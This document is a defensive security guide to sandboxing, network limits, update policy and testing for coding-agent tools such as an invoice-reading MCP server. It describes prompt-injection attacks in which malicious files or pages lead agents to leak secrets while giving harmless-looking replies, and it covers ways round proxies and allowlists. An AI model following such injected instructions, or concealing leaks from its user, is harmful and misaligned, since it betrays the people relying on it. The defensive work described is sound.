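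### Rules for the invoice reader

The invoice reader needs no network rules beyond the block it already has, because standard input and output work without a connection.

Suppose the publisher also offers a variant that posts each result to the office's accounting service. In VS Code, the narrowest rule for it would name one host:

```json
"invoice-reader": {
  "type": "stdio",
  "command": "/opt/invoice-reader/1.5.0-post/node",
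  "args": ["/opt/invoice-reader/1.5.0-post/server.js"],
  "sandboxEnabled": true,
  "sandbox": {
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["api.accounts.example.com"] }
  }
}
```

Allowing the server to connect only to the accounting service's host stops it from contacting a supplier's website or a package registry, but doesn't control what it does at the permitted host. If a malicious PDF takes over the server, the attacker could use the server to call other functions of the accounting service. An attacker with an account at the same service could have the server post the office's invoices to that account.

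A broker closes both gaps. The server goes back to having no network, and the administrator adds one line to its bubblewrap command so that it can reach the broker's socket:

```sh
  --ro-bind /run/invoice-broker /broker \
```

The broker runs under a different account and holds the accounting token. It accepts only a supplier on the office's list, a valid date and an amount below a limit. It then creates one entry at a fixed address, always in the office's own account. A hijacked server could still post a false amount for a real supplier, so somebody should approve entries before the office pays them.

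Writing and maintaining a broker takes more work than adding a domain to a list. The effort is probably worthwhile for an accounting service, since the permitted request is simple and a mistake could cost money. A tool that uses dozens of one service's functions would need a much larger broker, which would be harder to review.

### Why an allowlist is weaker than it looks

An allowlist permits access by host, but a host may carry material from thousands of publishers. The preset list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has 71 domains, including those of GitHub, npm and PyPI. An agent limited to that list could still have installed a package infected by the ChainDrop worm in August 2026, because npm itself served those packages.

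A permitted service can also carry data out. Claude Code's default list of permitted domains for cloud sessions includes cloud storage domains where any customer, including an attacker, can keep files. The proxy detects only a connection to a permitted domain. Anthropic acknowledges that any form of isolation with outgoing access can leak whatever the agent can read. Codex lets users restrict requests to methods meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads, but a request to read a page can still contain private data in its address.

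By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the connection, so a malicious program may be able to name a permitted host while sending its traffic to another host behind the same content delivery network. A proxy that decrypts traffic can detect this, but it can also read everything users send through it, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

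For each entry, the reviewer should therefore ask who can publish at the address and who can receive data there. A company's own package server is usually safer on both counts than a public code host. Copilot's firewall can limit a rule to one path on a server, such as a folder of approved packages. Cursor ignores paths, so its users would need to put those packages on a separate host name.

### NVIDIA's recommended controls

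The security team at NVIDIA that tests AI systems treats egress control as one of three mandatory protections for coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* separates these from further controls that it recommends:

| Control | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to known destinations | Mandatory | Stops data theft and remote control |
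| Block writes outside the working folder | Mandatory | Protects start-up files and installed programs |
| Block writes to agent configuration everywhere | Mandatory | Stops an attacker from adding hooks or MCP servers |
| Block reads outside the working folder | Recommended | Hides keys and other private files |
| Sandbox the editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers hooks, skills and local MCP servers |
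| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Limits the effect of kernel flaws |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Prevents reuse of an old approval |
| Supply secrets only when a task needs them | Recommended | Leaves less to steal |
| Rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Removes old secrets and code |

NVIDIA advises short network allowlists and a trusted server for domain name lookups, since a lookup can carry data out. An organisation should also keep a list of blocked destinations that users can't override. The operating system should enforce these rules because an application, though it can inspect a command before it starts, loses control once that command launches another program.

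NVIDIA's rule on exceptions conflicts with common product settings. Claude Code can save permission for a domain across sessions, and OpenAI (2026) reports that its staff can approve a type of action for a whole session. Asking every time leaves an attacker fewer old approvals to exploit, but it also creates more prompts for people to tire of. A short allowlist for routine destinations, with a new prompt for anything else, seems a reasonable compromise if prompts are rare.

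### What network limits do to attacks

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious web page could make an agent leak a secret. The user asked the agent to summarize the page, which contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address. In the main experiment, the agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless.

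The researchers then compared defences on one form of the attack, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to connect | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Marks around outside text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and marks | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the agent still followed the page's instructions and tried to connect in every run, but the network rule blocked each attempt. Lan and colleagues had placed the attacker's server outside the list, so the result shows that the block worked as designed, but not how often a real attacker could use a permitted service instead. The model was qwen2.5:7b, a small model from 2024, and the secret was directly in its context. Current models would probably follow fewer of these instructions, but a proxy applies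 the same rules whichever model is running.

Inspecting the content of requests is less dependable. When the page's instructions were to split the secret across several requests, the first request contained recognisable secret data in 26.3% of runs, compared with 96.7% when the agent sent it whole. Splitting also made the attack fail more often, because the model had more steps to get right.

Network rules can protect internal systems as well. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking private addresses and the internal services that give cloud machines their credentials. This can stop an attack even after the model follows a malicious instruction. It helps much less when the attack stays inside the application, for example by putting harmful commands into a database query.

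### What network limits do to ordinary work

These restrictions may make agents less useful, because agents need packages, documentation and search results. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) measured the effect on 12 coding agents using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The strictest setting allowed connections to 205 domains, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. All 12 agents completed fewer tasks under this setting, with drops of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their costs rose by 16% to 167%.

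Seven tasks were impossible under those rules. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights while leaving the network and folders open lowered it to 66.9%. Adding the allowlist, the read-only folders and the remaining restrictions lowered it by only another 1.8 points. The results do not isolate the effect of restricting the network, but they give little support to the idea that a broad allowlist severely impairs an agent's work.

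Network blocks were still the most common obstacle. Of 2,051 runs with complete records, 500 hit at least one block, and those runs averaged 10.5 blocked connections. The allowlist by itself made only one task impossible, because agents could usually get an equivalent package from a permitted host, though finding it took time and money. In a closer study of two tasks, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled, mostly because the agent built tools from source or looked for substitute data.

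Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the restrictions in advance. An agent that starts with a list of permitted sources might waste fewer attempts. They also tested a long allowlist, so a complete block would probably hinder agents more on tasks that need new packages. It may hinder them very little when the dependencies are already installed.

### Packages, documentation and search

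An internal mirror, a server with copies of approved packages, is the best replacement for public registries. The agent can install what it needs during a task, but only versions the office has accepted. A mirror that automatically fetches anything the agent requests offers much less protection. It would pass on a malicious new release, and its requests to the public registry could carry data out in package names. Somebody has to add packages to a stricter mirror, which may delay unusual projects.

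Saved documentation works well for a stable library, because the office can put the manual for the installed version in a folder the agent can read, but it works badly for a new error message or a service that changes every week. A search cache contains more material. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains and does not open live pages, and OpenAI allows only this mode in its own deployment. An attacker can't change the text between indexing and reading, and the agent's search sends no request to the attacker's site. But a malicious page may already be in the index, so the agent should still treat the results as untrusted.

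For live research, the office can use a separate reading agent with web access but no private files, credentials or other tools. The working agent sends it a question and receives an answer. A hostile page can mislead the reading agent but can't obtain private files from it. The answer could still contain a prompt injection, so fixed fields such as a version number and a link are safer than free text.

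If the working agent has already read a malicious invoice, it might put private details into its question, and the reading agent could pass them to a website. To prevent this, the user can write the question, or the working agent can send it before opening any private or untrusted material. Both options are awkward for a long investigation in which each answer leads to another question, so mirrors and saved documentation are better for routine work, with the reading agent used for questions they don't cover.

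## Installing updates by decision instead of automatically

Now that the office has packaged the invoice reader and cut off its network access, the program changes only when somebody replaces it, so fixes no longer arrive automatically. A fast update channel can deliver a fix or a malicious release within hours, and a slow one delays both.

The office therefore has to decide how long to wait before installing each kind of release and what to check in the meantime. These decisions depend on whether the greater danger is a flaw in the installed version or malicious code in the next one.

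### The case for automatic updates

Web browsers are the best argument for automatic updates. They constantly run code from strangers, attackers study every fix, and most users would put off updates if they had to approve each one. The main browsers therefore install fixes automatically.

For coding agents, too, updates can either fix a flaw or help an attack. Updating the agent was the only full remedy that AIR found for Plugin4Shell, the flaw that defeated commit pins. But AIR's attack needed no click from users whose plugins updated automatically. An office could sensibly leave automatic updates on for the agent and turn them off for its plugins.

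GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes another flaw in Claude Code, which let commands write to protected folders. Users with automatic updates received the fix without doing anything, while everyone else had to install it. Backslash Security, a security vendor, describes a Claude Code fix that came with only a line in the changelog and no advisory. Cautious teams that pinned a version or updated on a schedule remained exposed. Claude Code had about 30 updates in May, so few offices could review each one.

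Ordinary libraries also tend to improve with updates. Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025), in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, studied projects that use the 500 most popular libraries in Maven, the main Java registry. They called a pinned version stale if a newer compatible release already existed when the project came out. Over 60% of the projects had stale pins. Upgrading would have reduced known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases and introduced new ones in 3%. The vulnerability figures cover accidental flaws, so they don't show how often upgrading would have introduced malicious code.

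The Maven results are a good reason to update, but a weaker reason to update within minutes, because some of the pinned versions were more than a year out of date. Before the 2017 breach that exposed data on more than 140 million people, Equifax had left an available fix uninstalled for over two months. An office that reviews and installs most releases within a week or two would avoid delays that long.

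### What outdated dependencies cost

Hardly anyone updates the dependencies of skills, so many skills use versions with known flaws. In their study of ClawHub, Li, Guo and colleagues checked skills' dependencies against a public database of known flaws, which they could do only for skills with a Python requirements file or an npm lock file. Of the skills whose dependencies they could resolve to exact versions, 1,555 (49.6%) used a version with a known flaw.

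Most of these skills were already outdated when they were published, with at least one publicly known flaw in 78.3% of them. The scanner chose a version when the author had named a package without one, but the share was still 57.1% when the researchers counted only versions that authors had pinned. Flaws already public when a skill was published had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed release almost always existed.

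Most of the vulnerable exact Python pins (85.8%) came from five authors who had saved a list of every Python package on their computers and published it with their skills. One author had copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. A check at publication would have caught these versions, whereas a faster update system would have had to replace them afterwards.

Six months later, 88.7% of the advisories still applied. Authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases, even though 55% of the affected skills had released a new version. A new version is therefore poor evidence that the author has updated the skill's dependencies.

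These figures greatly overstate the danger. Input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. Many skills listed a package that they never loaded, or loaded it without calling the faulty function. Only five of the 47 had one of the most worrying kinds of flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run code. The researchers also tried to exploit 14 outdated dependencies in a sandbox, and none of the attempts worked.

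An office can't apply the 3.0% to every component, though. The invoice reader passes strangers' files to a PDF library, so an attacker can reach a flaw in that library by sending an invoice. One of the three advisories behind most of the 47 cases concerned an infinite loop in PyPDF2, a Python library for PDFs. For each published flaw, the reviewer should check whether the component calls the affected function and whether a stranger can influence the function's input. A flaw in an unused function can wait for the next routine update.

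### Cooldowns

A cooldown is a rule against installing a new release until it has been public for a set time. The delay gives other people a chance to find malicious code and have the registry remove it. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, credits the name to William Woodruff, who argued for the practice in November 2025. Woodruff found that eight of the ten supply chain attacks he examined had windows of opportunity under a week.

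Package managers soon adopted the idea. With npm 11.10.0 or later, a project can require releases to be at least seven days old with one line in its `.npmrc` file:

```ini
min-release-age=7
```

Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has by default waited three days before proposing a new release (Willison, 2026, *Quoting GitHub Changelog*). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases the length of this wait, or cooldown, on a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. In most of them, a cooldown could have kept the bad release out. In September 2025, for example, malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages were online for roughly two hours. Together, the packages had more than two billion downloads a week.

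Both reviews may overstate the benefit of cooldowns, because they could include only attacks that had been discovered. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) adds that attackers may respond by delaying their malicious code until the usual waiting period is over.

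Few projects used cooldowns while they were optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular repositories in the feature's first ten months. Most adopters that set a general delay chose seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool, so GitHub's default will probably protect more projects than advice alone did.

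Several details can weaken a cooldown:

- A command typed outside the project may ignore the project's setting.
- For GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures the age of the commit, not of the release, so an old commit released yesterday passes at once.
- VS Code waits only two hours before updating an extension automatically, and skips the wait for publishers it trusts, including Microsoft and OpenAI.
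- Delays add up. If the invoice reader's publisher waits seven days for a new PDF library and the office waits three more for the publisher's release, a fix takes at least ten days to arrive.

*YUL* (2026), a paper on coding agents and their dependencies, notes that an update bot detects an outdated dependency only after a developer has uploaded the code that uses it. A cooldown adds days to that delay.

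### An 11-hour release

Suppose a malicious release is available for 11 hours, as in the Cursor incident, and then withdrawn. A tool that checks for updates once every *T* hours, at a random time, gets the bad release if its check falls within those hours. If the tool also waits *c* hours before accepting any release, only the part of the window after the wait matters. As long as *T* is at least 11, the chance is

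max(0, 11 − *c*) / *T*

| Update rule | Chance of installing the bad release | Average wait for a good release |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 11/24, or 46% | 12 hours |
| Once a day, after a two-hour wait | 9/24, or 38% | 14 hours |
| Once a week | 11/168, or 6.5% | 3.5 days |
| Once a day, after a three-day wait | 0% | 3.5 days |

The last two rules deliver fixes equally late on average, but only the three-day wait avoids the bad release. Updating less often makes a machine less likely to install that release, but one that does may keep it until the following week. The difference is greater for a whole office. If 20 machines each update once a week at independent times, the chance that at least one installs the bad release is 1 − (157/168)²⁰, or about 74%.

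The figure of zero depends on someone finding and withdrawing the release within three days, and on the updater skipping withdrawn releases. If the release stayed up for ten days, a tool that checks daily and installs releases once they are three days old would certainly install it.

### How quickly attackers use a fix

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new code, work out what the change prevents and attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. This used to take skill and often days or weeks, which gave users some time to update, but AI agents have made it considerably faster.

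Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes a system called exploit_agent that researchers found on an attacker's exposed server. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, the system watched popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, wrote an attack and launched it, all without human involvement.

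*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm a16z, describes a case that the security company GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August, one person directed a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, at a print-management server whose flaws had become public four days earlier. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours, and the campaign reached 395 organisations. If a fix was available from the first day, a policy of waiting three days before installing updates would have left about a day to install it, and a seven-day wait would have been too long.

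Sometimes even an immediate update is too late. Ezra and Zhang also describe two flaws in the PHP programming language that leaked early, so attacks began 12 hours before the fix came out. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose agents found a flaw before the patch was public, working from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. In such cases, restricted permissions are the main protection until a fix is available.

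Advisories don't identify every urgent fix either. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had publicly available models study Linux kernel fixes and attack Android devices that lacked them. This produced 17 working exploits. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins, and the fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones. A rule that speeds up only releases with an advisory would have missed most of these fixes.

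### Exceptions for urgent fixes

Cooldowns therefore need an exception for urgent fixes. Dependabot's default wait does not apply to security updates. Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, lifts the wait for a package if the installed version has a known flaw.

An attacker can also call a malicious release an urgent fix. The office should look for confirmation from a source other than the account that published the release, such as an advisory database or the researcher who found the flaw. It should also limit the exception to one version. In the experimental cooldown feature of Cargo, the package manager for Rust, the developer names an exact release and Cargo records it in the lock file. An exception for a whole package is riskier because people forget to remove it, and it then covers any later malicious release.

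The right speed depends mostly on who can reach the flaw. Any stranger can send requests to a public web server, while an attacker has to get a file into the invoice folder to reach the invoice reader, whose sandbox would then limit the damage. These times seem reasonable for a small office:

| Release | When to install it |
|---|---|
| Fix for a flaw that attackers are using, or that a malicious invoice could trigger | The same day, after a short review |
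| Fix for a function the component never calls | With the next routine update |
| New feature or ordinary bug fix | After at least seven days, in a monthly batch |
| Update to the browser or the agent itself | Automatically, or within a day if the office tests it first |

Following the last line means accepting some risk of a malicious release, but a known flaw in a browser or agent is particularly dangerous because these programs read material from strangers all day and often have more access than any component. They are also too large for the office to realistically review itself. The office can still choose the source of an update carefully, which matters because the attackers in the Cursor incident changed the marketplace's copy and not the publisher's.

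### If everyone waits

One objection is that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. The self-published essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that early installers become unpaid testers while everyone else waits for them to be attacked. If everybody waited seven days, malicious code would reach its first victims on day eight.

The reply is that security companies find many of these attacks by scanning new releases on public registries as they appear, without waiting for a victim. Each discovery brings them publicity. In the forum discussion of the essay, a commenter who appears to be Woodruff points out that scanners caught the malicious releases of Trivy and LiteLLM, two widely used tools. Some users were also attacked, but discovering the malicious releases didn't depend on them.

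This reply is convincing for popular packages on npm or PyPI, where scanners check the same file that users install. It is weaker for code that stays harmless until it reaches a particular victim, and for sources that few outsiders scan, such as the marketplace cache in the Cursor incident.

The essay proposes an upload queue instead, where the registry holds every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. Debian, a Linux distribution, holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue would give scanners as much time as a cooldown does, and would also protect people who never configured a cooldown. The registry could also notify all of a project's maintainers, who might notice a release that none of them had made. Urgent fixes would still need a faster route, and somebody at the registry would have to decide which releases qualify.

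In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, the forum user quad prefers sending each release to a growing share of users. This limits how many users a bad release harms, but some still receive it first. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a release's age is weak evidence of its safety, and recommends inspecting each release. Sonatype sells such inspection, but the point is fair, and an office can do some inspection itself during the waiting period.

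### What signatures and provenance prove

Several systems help an updater check where a release came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) compares the main ones, each of which checks something narrower than whether the release is safe.

| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Somebody with the publisher's key signed exactly this file | Malicious code signed by the publisher or with a stolen key |
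| Build provenance | Which source code and build system produced the file | A correct build of malicious source code |
| Transparency log | The record is public, and nobody can quietly change it later | A malicious release that its publisher recorded openly |
| The Update Framework | The file is authentic and current, even if an attacker has stolen some of the keys | A malicious release that enough key holders signed |

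To sign updates, a publisher usually has to protect a private key for years. Sigstore, which npm and PyPI use, removes that need by issuing a short-lived certificate when the publisher logs in, often through an automated build service. It records the signature in a public log. Anyone who takes over the publisher's account or build service can still obtain a valid signature, as the ChainDrop attackers did.

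Build provenance is a signed statement of how a file was built. SLSA, the best-known standard for it, covers the source repository and the build environment. A reviewer can use provenance to find which commit to read. It would not have blocked the malicious version of Amazon Q, because the attacker's change was in the official source code.

A transparency log lets users check that they all see the same record. The log for the Go programming language records the digest of every module version, so a publisher cannot give one user different code under the same version number without being noticed. The log also records malicious modules, so an entry does not show that a module is safe.

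The Update Framework (TUF) protects the update system itself. It divides signing among several roles, can require more than one key for important changes, and lets a project replace stolen keys. It also guards against an attacker who controls a download server and keeps offering an old version with a known flaw. The old version's signature would still be valid, but TUF's signed records have version numbers and expiry dates, so the updater can detect when they are out of date.

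The xz-utils backdoor of 2024 shows why these measures are not enough. The attacker spent a long time gaining the trust of the maintainer of this widely used compression tool, then released malicious versions with valid signatures. Those versions would have passed every check of origin because they did come from the project.

These mechanisms are still worth using because they detect files changed after publication. An updater that required Anthropic's own signature would probably have rejected the tampered extension in the Cursor incident. But for many agent components, there is nothing to check. Red Hat reported in August 2026 that the marketplace for Claude Code plugins had no code signing and no central vetting.

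McCann also points out that these records don't show which registry supplied a package. If an office has a private package and an attacker publishes a public one with the same name and a higher version number, an updater that searches both the private and public registries may choose the attacker's. A researcher demonstrated this against Apple, Microsoft and more than 30 other organisations in 2021. The updater should therefore take each package only from the registry the office has named for it.

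### Approving changed tool definitions again

An update can change the tool definitions the model reads as well as the code the computer runs, so approval should cover the full definitions. The application can save a digest of each approved definition and check it against what the server returns each time it requests the tool list. It should put the fields in a fixed order before computing a digest, so that harmless reordering doesn't look like a change.

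If a tool's definition has changed, or the tool was not on the approved list, the application should keep the definition from the model until somebody approves it. Blocking only calls to the tool is not enough, because the model would still read its description.

The approval request should show the old and new text side by side. With only the message "this tool has changed", users have nothing to judge, and most will accept the change. In an office, an administrator can review the change once for everyone, so users also see fewer prompts.

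For a remote MCP server, this comparison is the only part of the update the user can control, and the server's behavior can change even if the definitions stay the same.

### The update procedure

Somebody at the office should follow the publisher's releases and the advisories for the libraries in the component's lock file. When a new version appears, the administrator takes these steps:

1. Decide whether the release is urgent or can wait out the cooldown.
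2. Download it on a machine that does not run the agent, then check its digest and any signature.
3. Compare its code, dependencies, permissions and tool definitions with the approved version.
4. Ask for a new approval if the permissions or tool definitions have changed.
5. Install it on a few machines before the rest.
6. Keep the old version ready until the new one has proved reliable.

The agent takes no part in the download. If it could install updates, a prompt injection could ask it to install one.

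Suppose the publisher releases version 1.6.0 of the invoice reader. It contains a new PDF library that fixes a flaw through which a malicious invoice could run code. The administrator unpacks it next to version 1.5.0 without starting it and compares the two folders. The administrator then starts the new version once inside the sandbox, saves its reply to `tools/list` and compares that too:

```sh
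diff -ru invoice-reader-1.5.0 invoice-reader-1.6.0
diff <(jq -S . tools-1.5.0.json) <(jq -S . tools-1.6.0.json)
```

The first command covers the bundled dependencies as well as the publisher's own code. For compiled programs and the text-recognition model, it can show only that a file has changed, not how, so the administrator has to check those files against the publisher's list of versions and digests. In the second command, `jq -S` sorts the fields before the comparison.

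| Part | Version 1.5.0 | Version 1.6.0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF library | 3.6.0 | 3.6.1 | Accept after reading the change, because it fixes the flaw |
| Tool parameters | `file` | `file` and `folder` | Needs a new approval |
| Permissions | Read the invoice folder | Read any folder the user chooses | Refuse |
| Network | None | None | No change |

The publisher has combined an urgent fix with a feature that lets the model read from other folders. The office wants the fix today but doesn't need the feature. It asks the publisher for a version 1.5.1 whose only change is the new library, or builds one itself if the licence allows. Publishers can make this easier by releasing security fixes separately, since a reviewer can read a change of a few lines much faster than a whole new version.

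If neither option is available, the office can install 1.6.0 with the old permission list. The sandbox would still limit the server to the invoice folder, so any attempt to read another folder would fail. Somebody would still have to approve the new parameter, because it would be visible to the model.

The administrator installs version 1.5.1 on two of the office's 20 machines and has their users read a few ordinary invoices and a scan. This stage might last several days for a routine release, but an hour may be enough to find out whether the program still works after an urgent fix. Testing on a few machines first is a good way to find broken features, but it may not reveal a malicious release that works normally, so its main security benefit is that fewer machines are exposed.

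Each version has its own folder, so the administrator can switch to the new version by changing the path in the launch entry and go back by restoring the old path. The old permission list and tool definitions should stay with the old version. Going back also restores the old flaw, so if version 1.5.1 fails, the office should stop opening invoices from unknown senders until it has a working fix.

Restoring an old version doesn't undo what a malicious one has done. In the Cursor incident, removing the extension left the attacker's login key on the machine. After a malicious update, the office should replace every password and key the component could read, and rebuild any machine where it could write outside its own folder. The invoice reader has no credentials or permanent storage, so the administrator would mainly need to check the amounts it returned while the malicious version was installed.

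## Testing a component before approval and watching it afterwards

A reviewer still has to check that the earlier steps worked. The publisher may have left a run-time download in the package, or the administrator may have granted a permission that the component never uses. The reviewer runs six tests that can reveal such mistakes, using a spare machine and an account that has never run the component and holds no real passwords or keys.

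| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start it offline | Every feature works | It stops, waits or reports a missing file |
| Install it twice, at least a week apart | Both copies have the same digest | The digests differ |
| List every address in its code and text | The reviewer can explain each one, and none supplies code, instructions or settings | An address has no explanation or supplies any of these |
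| Remove one permission at a time | The task breaks each time | The task still works, so the permission is unnecessary |
| Record connections and file access | Everything recorded is on the permission list | Anything else appears, even a blocked attempt |
| Repeat the same calls across sessions | Definitions and answers stay the same | Either changes without explanation |

The reviewer withholds approval if any test fails without explanation. If a component needs a live service, the reviewer allows it to reach only that service's host during the offline test, and compares definitions rather than answers in the final test.

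### Running the tests

For the invoice reader, the reviewer keeps ten invoices with known answers, three of them scans, and tests with all ten every time. If the reviewer removes the temporary folder, the server still reads ordinary PDFs but fails on every scan. A reviewer who tested without scans would therefore have removed a permission the task needs.

To compare two installations, the reviewer needs one digest for the whole folder. To check addresses, the reviewer needs a list with each one printed once. These commands, run inside the component's folder, produce both:

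```sh
find . -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum | sha256sum
grep -rhoE "https?://[^\"' )>]+" . | sort -u
```

Different digests mean that something changed, but equal digests don't rule out an unpinned library, because it may have had no new release that week. The address list is incomplete if the program builds an address from pieces, which is one reason to record the program's connections as well.

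On Linux, `strace` records the requests a program makes to the operating system. Here the script contains the invoice reader's bubblewrap command:

```sh
strace -f -e trace=%file,%network,%process -o run.log ./start-invoice-reader.sh
```

For the last test, the reviewer saves the server's tool list before the first call, after 50 calls, on a new connection and a week later. The reviewer should request the list directly from the server, because the application may be showing a saved copy. The Model Context Protocol now lets a server set how long a client may reuse the list.

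The results for the original invoice reader and the packaged version 1.5.1 might look like this:

| Test | Original, started with `npx` | Packaged version 1.5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline start | Fail: `npx` cannot download the server | Pass, including scans |
| Two installations | Fail: two libraries changed within a week | Pass |
| Addresses | Fail: settings, image program and model come from outside | Pass: only links for human readers remain |
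| Permissions | Fail: it works without access to the user's other files | Pass: removing any one breaks the task |
| Recorded activity | Fail: it contacts the registry and the publisher's website | Pass: no connection attempts |
| Repeated calls | Fail: the publisher edited the note in the tool description | Pass |

### What automated checks can detect

Three kinds of automated check can supplement these tests. A static scanner searches the files for known patterns without running them. A model-based reviewer is an LLM that reads the instructions and code together and checks whether they fit the component's purpose. Sandboxed execution runs the component in isolation and records what it does.

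| Method | Detects best | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | Unpinned packages, piped installers, known malware | Harmful instructions in ordinary language |
| Model-based reviewer | A step that does not fit the stated task | Pages that change later, as in the brand-landingpage experiment |
| Sandboxed execution | Connections, file changes and hidden downloads | Anything the trial does not trigger |

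*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared inspecting a skill's files with running the skill. It covered 6,309 moderately popular skills from two marketplaces, SkillsMP and ClawHub. A Claude model read every file in each skill and listed what the skill could do, while fixed checks looked for signs such as piped installers. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and a Gemini model judged the record of the run for most of them. Earlier studies had run only skills that already looked suspicious, so they revealed little about what harmless skills can do.

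| Action | Skills whose files made it possible | Skills with the action recorded in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands | About 50% | 518 (8%) |
| Writing files | 31% | 2,571 (41%) |
| Contacting outside addresses | 31% | 286 (5%) |
| Reading credentials | 13% | 344 (5%) |

Pandey and colleagues treat the recorded activity as a lower bound on what a skill can do, because one session follows only a few of the possible paths through the skill's code. For example, they found a family of skills with a setup script that writes lasting agent settings, but the agent never ran the script because no other file mentions it. The sandbox also had no open internet access, which may have stopped some behaviour early.

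The recorded figures can also be too high, because the agent running a skill takes actions of its own. That probably explains why more skills wrote files than seemed able to. The shell figure is doubtful for the same reason. Exactly 518 skills also read environment variables, the same number that had gone through a different Claude model from the rest. In a smaller group with control runs, the agent used a shell and read the environment in every control run. If these are the same 518 skills, the 8% reflects the agent's behaviour more than the skills'. A reviewer can avoid this problem by recording the agent once without the component and subtracting those actions from the results.

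Reading skills and running them also revealed different risks. Of the 3,339 skills with a risk found by either method, only 978 (29%) had one found by both. Reading found unvetted outside packages in 703 skills, while running found them in only one. Running was better at detecting problems that spread from one part of a skill to others.

Among the powerful skills, those with high or critical exposure, the scanner judged 1,306 harmless and 315 suspicious or malicious. The researchers read in full 140 skills judged harmless, drawn from the whole collection, and found no missed threat. But they work mainly at Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside has checked its labels. When they scanned 89 skills again, the verdict stayed the same only 84% of the time.

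### How well scanners detect malicious skills

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they treated as harmless. A model had written 3,214 of the malicious skills, and the researchers kept only those whose attack worked in a sandbox. These are six of the results:

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
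|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, with a model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, patterns only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

A scanner's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Attention Tracker, a general detector of prompt injection, flagged all 7,944 skills, so it caught every malicious skill but also flagged every harmless one. Even Sentry's scanner would produce mostly false alarms in a normal marketplace. If 10 of 1,000 skills were malicious, it would flag nearly all 10 and about 232 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 25 would be correct.

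Attacks written as instructions (prompt injection) were harder for most scanners to detect than attacks that used code. AI-Infra-Guard found over 99% of the code attacks but 74.8% of the prompt injection attacks. According to the paper's summary, the strongest scanner's detection rate also falls sharply on prompt injection, but in the paper's results Sentry found 97.6% of these attacks.

The choice of test skills matters as much as the choice of scanner. VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9% on the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from real attacks. Most of those skills contained instructions for the agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware of that kind but would be unreliable for detecting a new attack.

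Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured how much a sandbox adds. They gave the same model-based reviewer different evidence about 140 skills:

| Evidence given to the reviewer | Malicious skills found, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and static scan | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
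| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped most. But each skill ran only once, for at most five minutes, and the agent was told to skip dangerous steps and note them. The combined system still missed 12 malicious skills. One of its five false alarms was a skill called research-lookup, which contained a piped installer from a legitimate vendor. That skill may be harmless, but it would fail the address test because the vendor can change the installer at any time.

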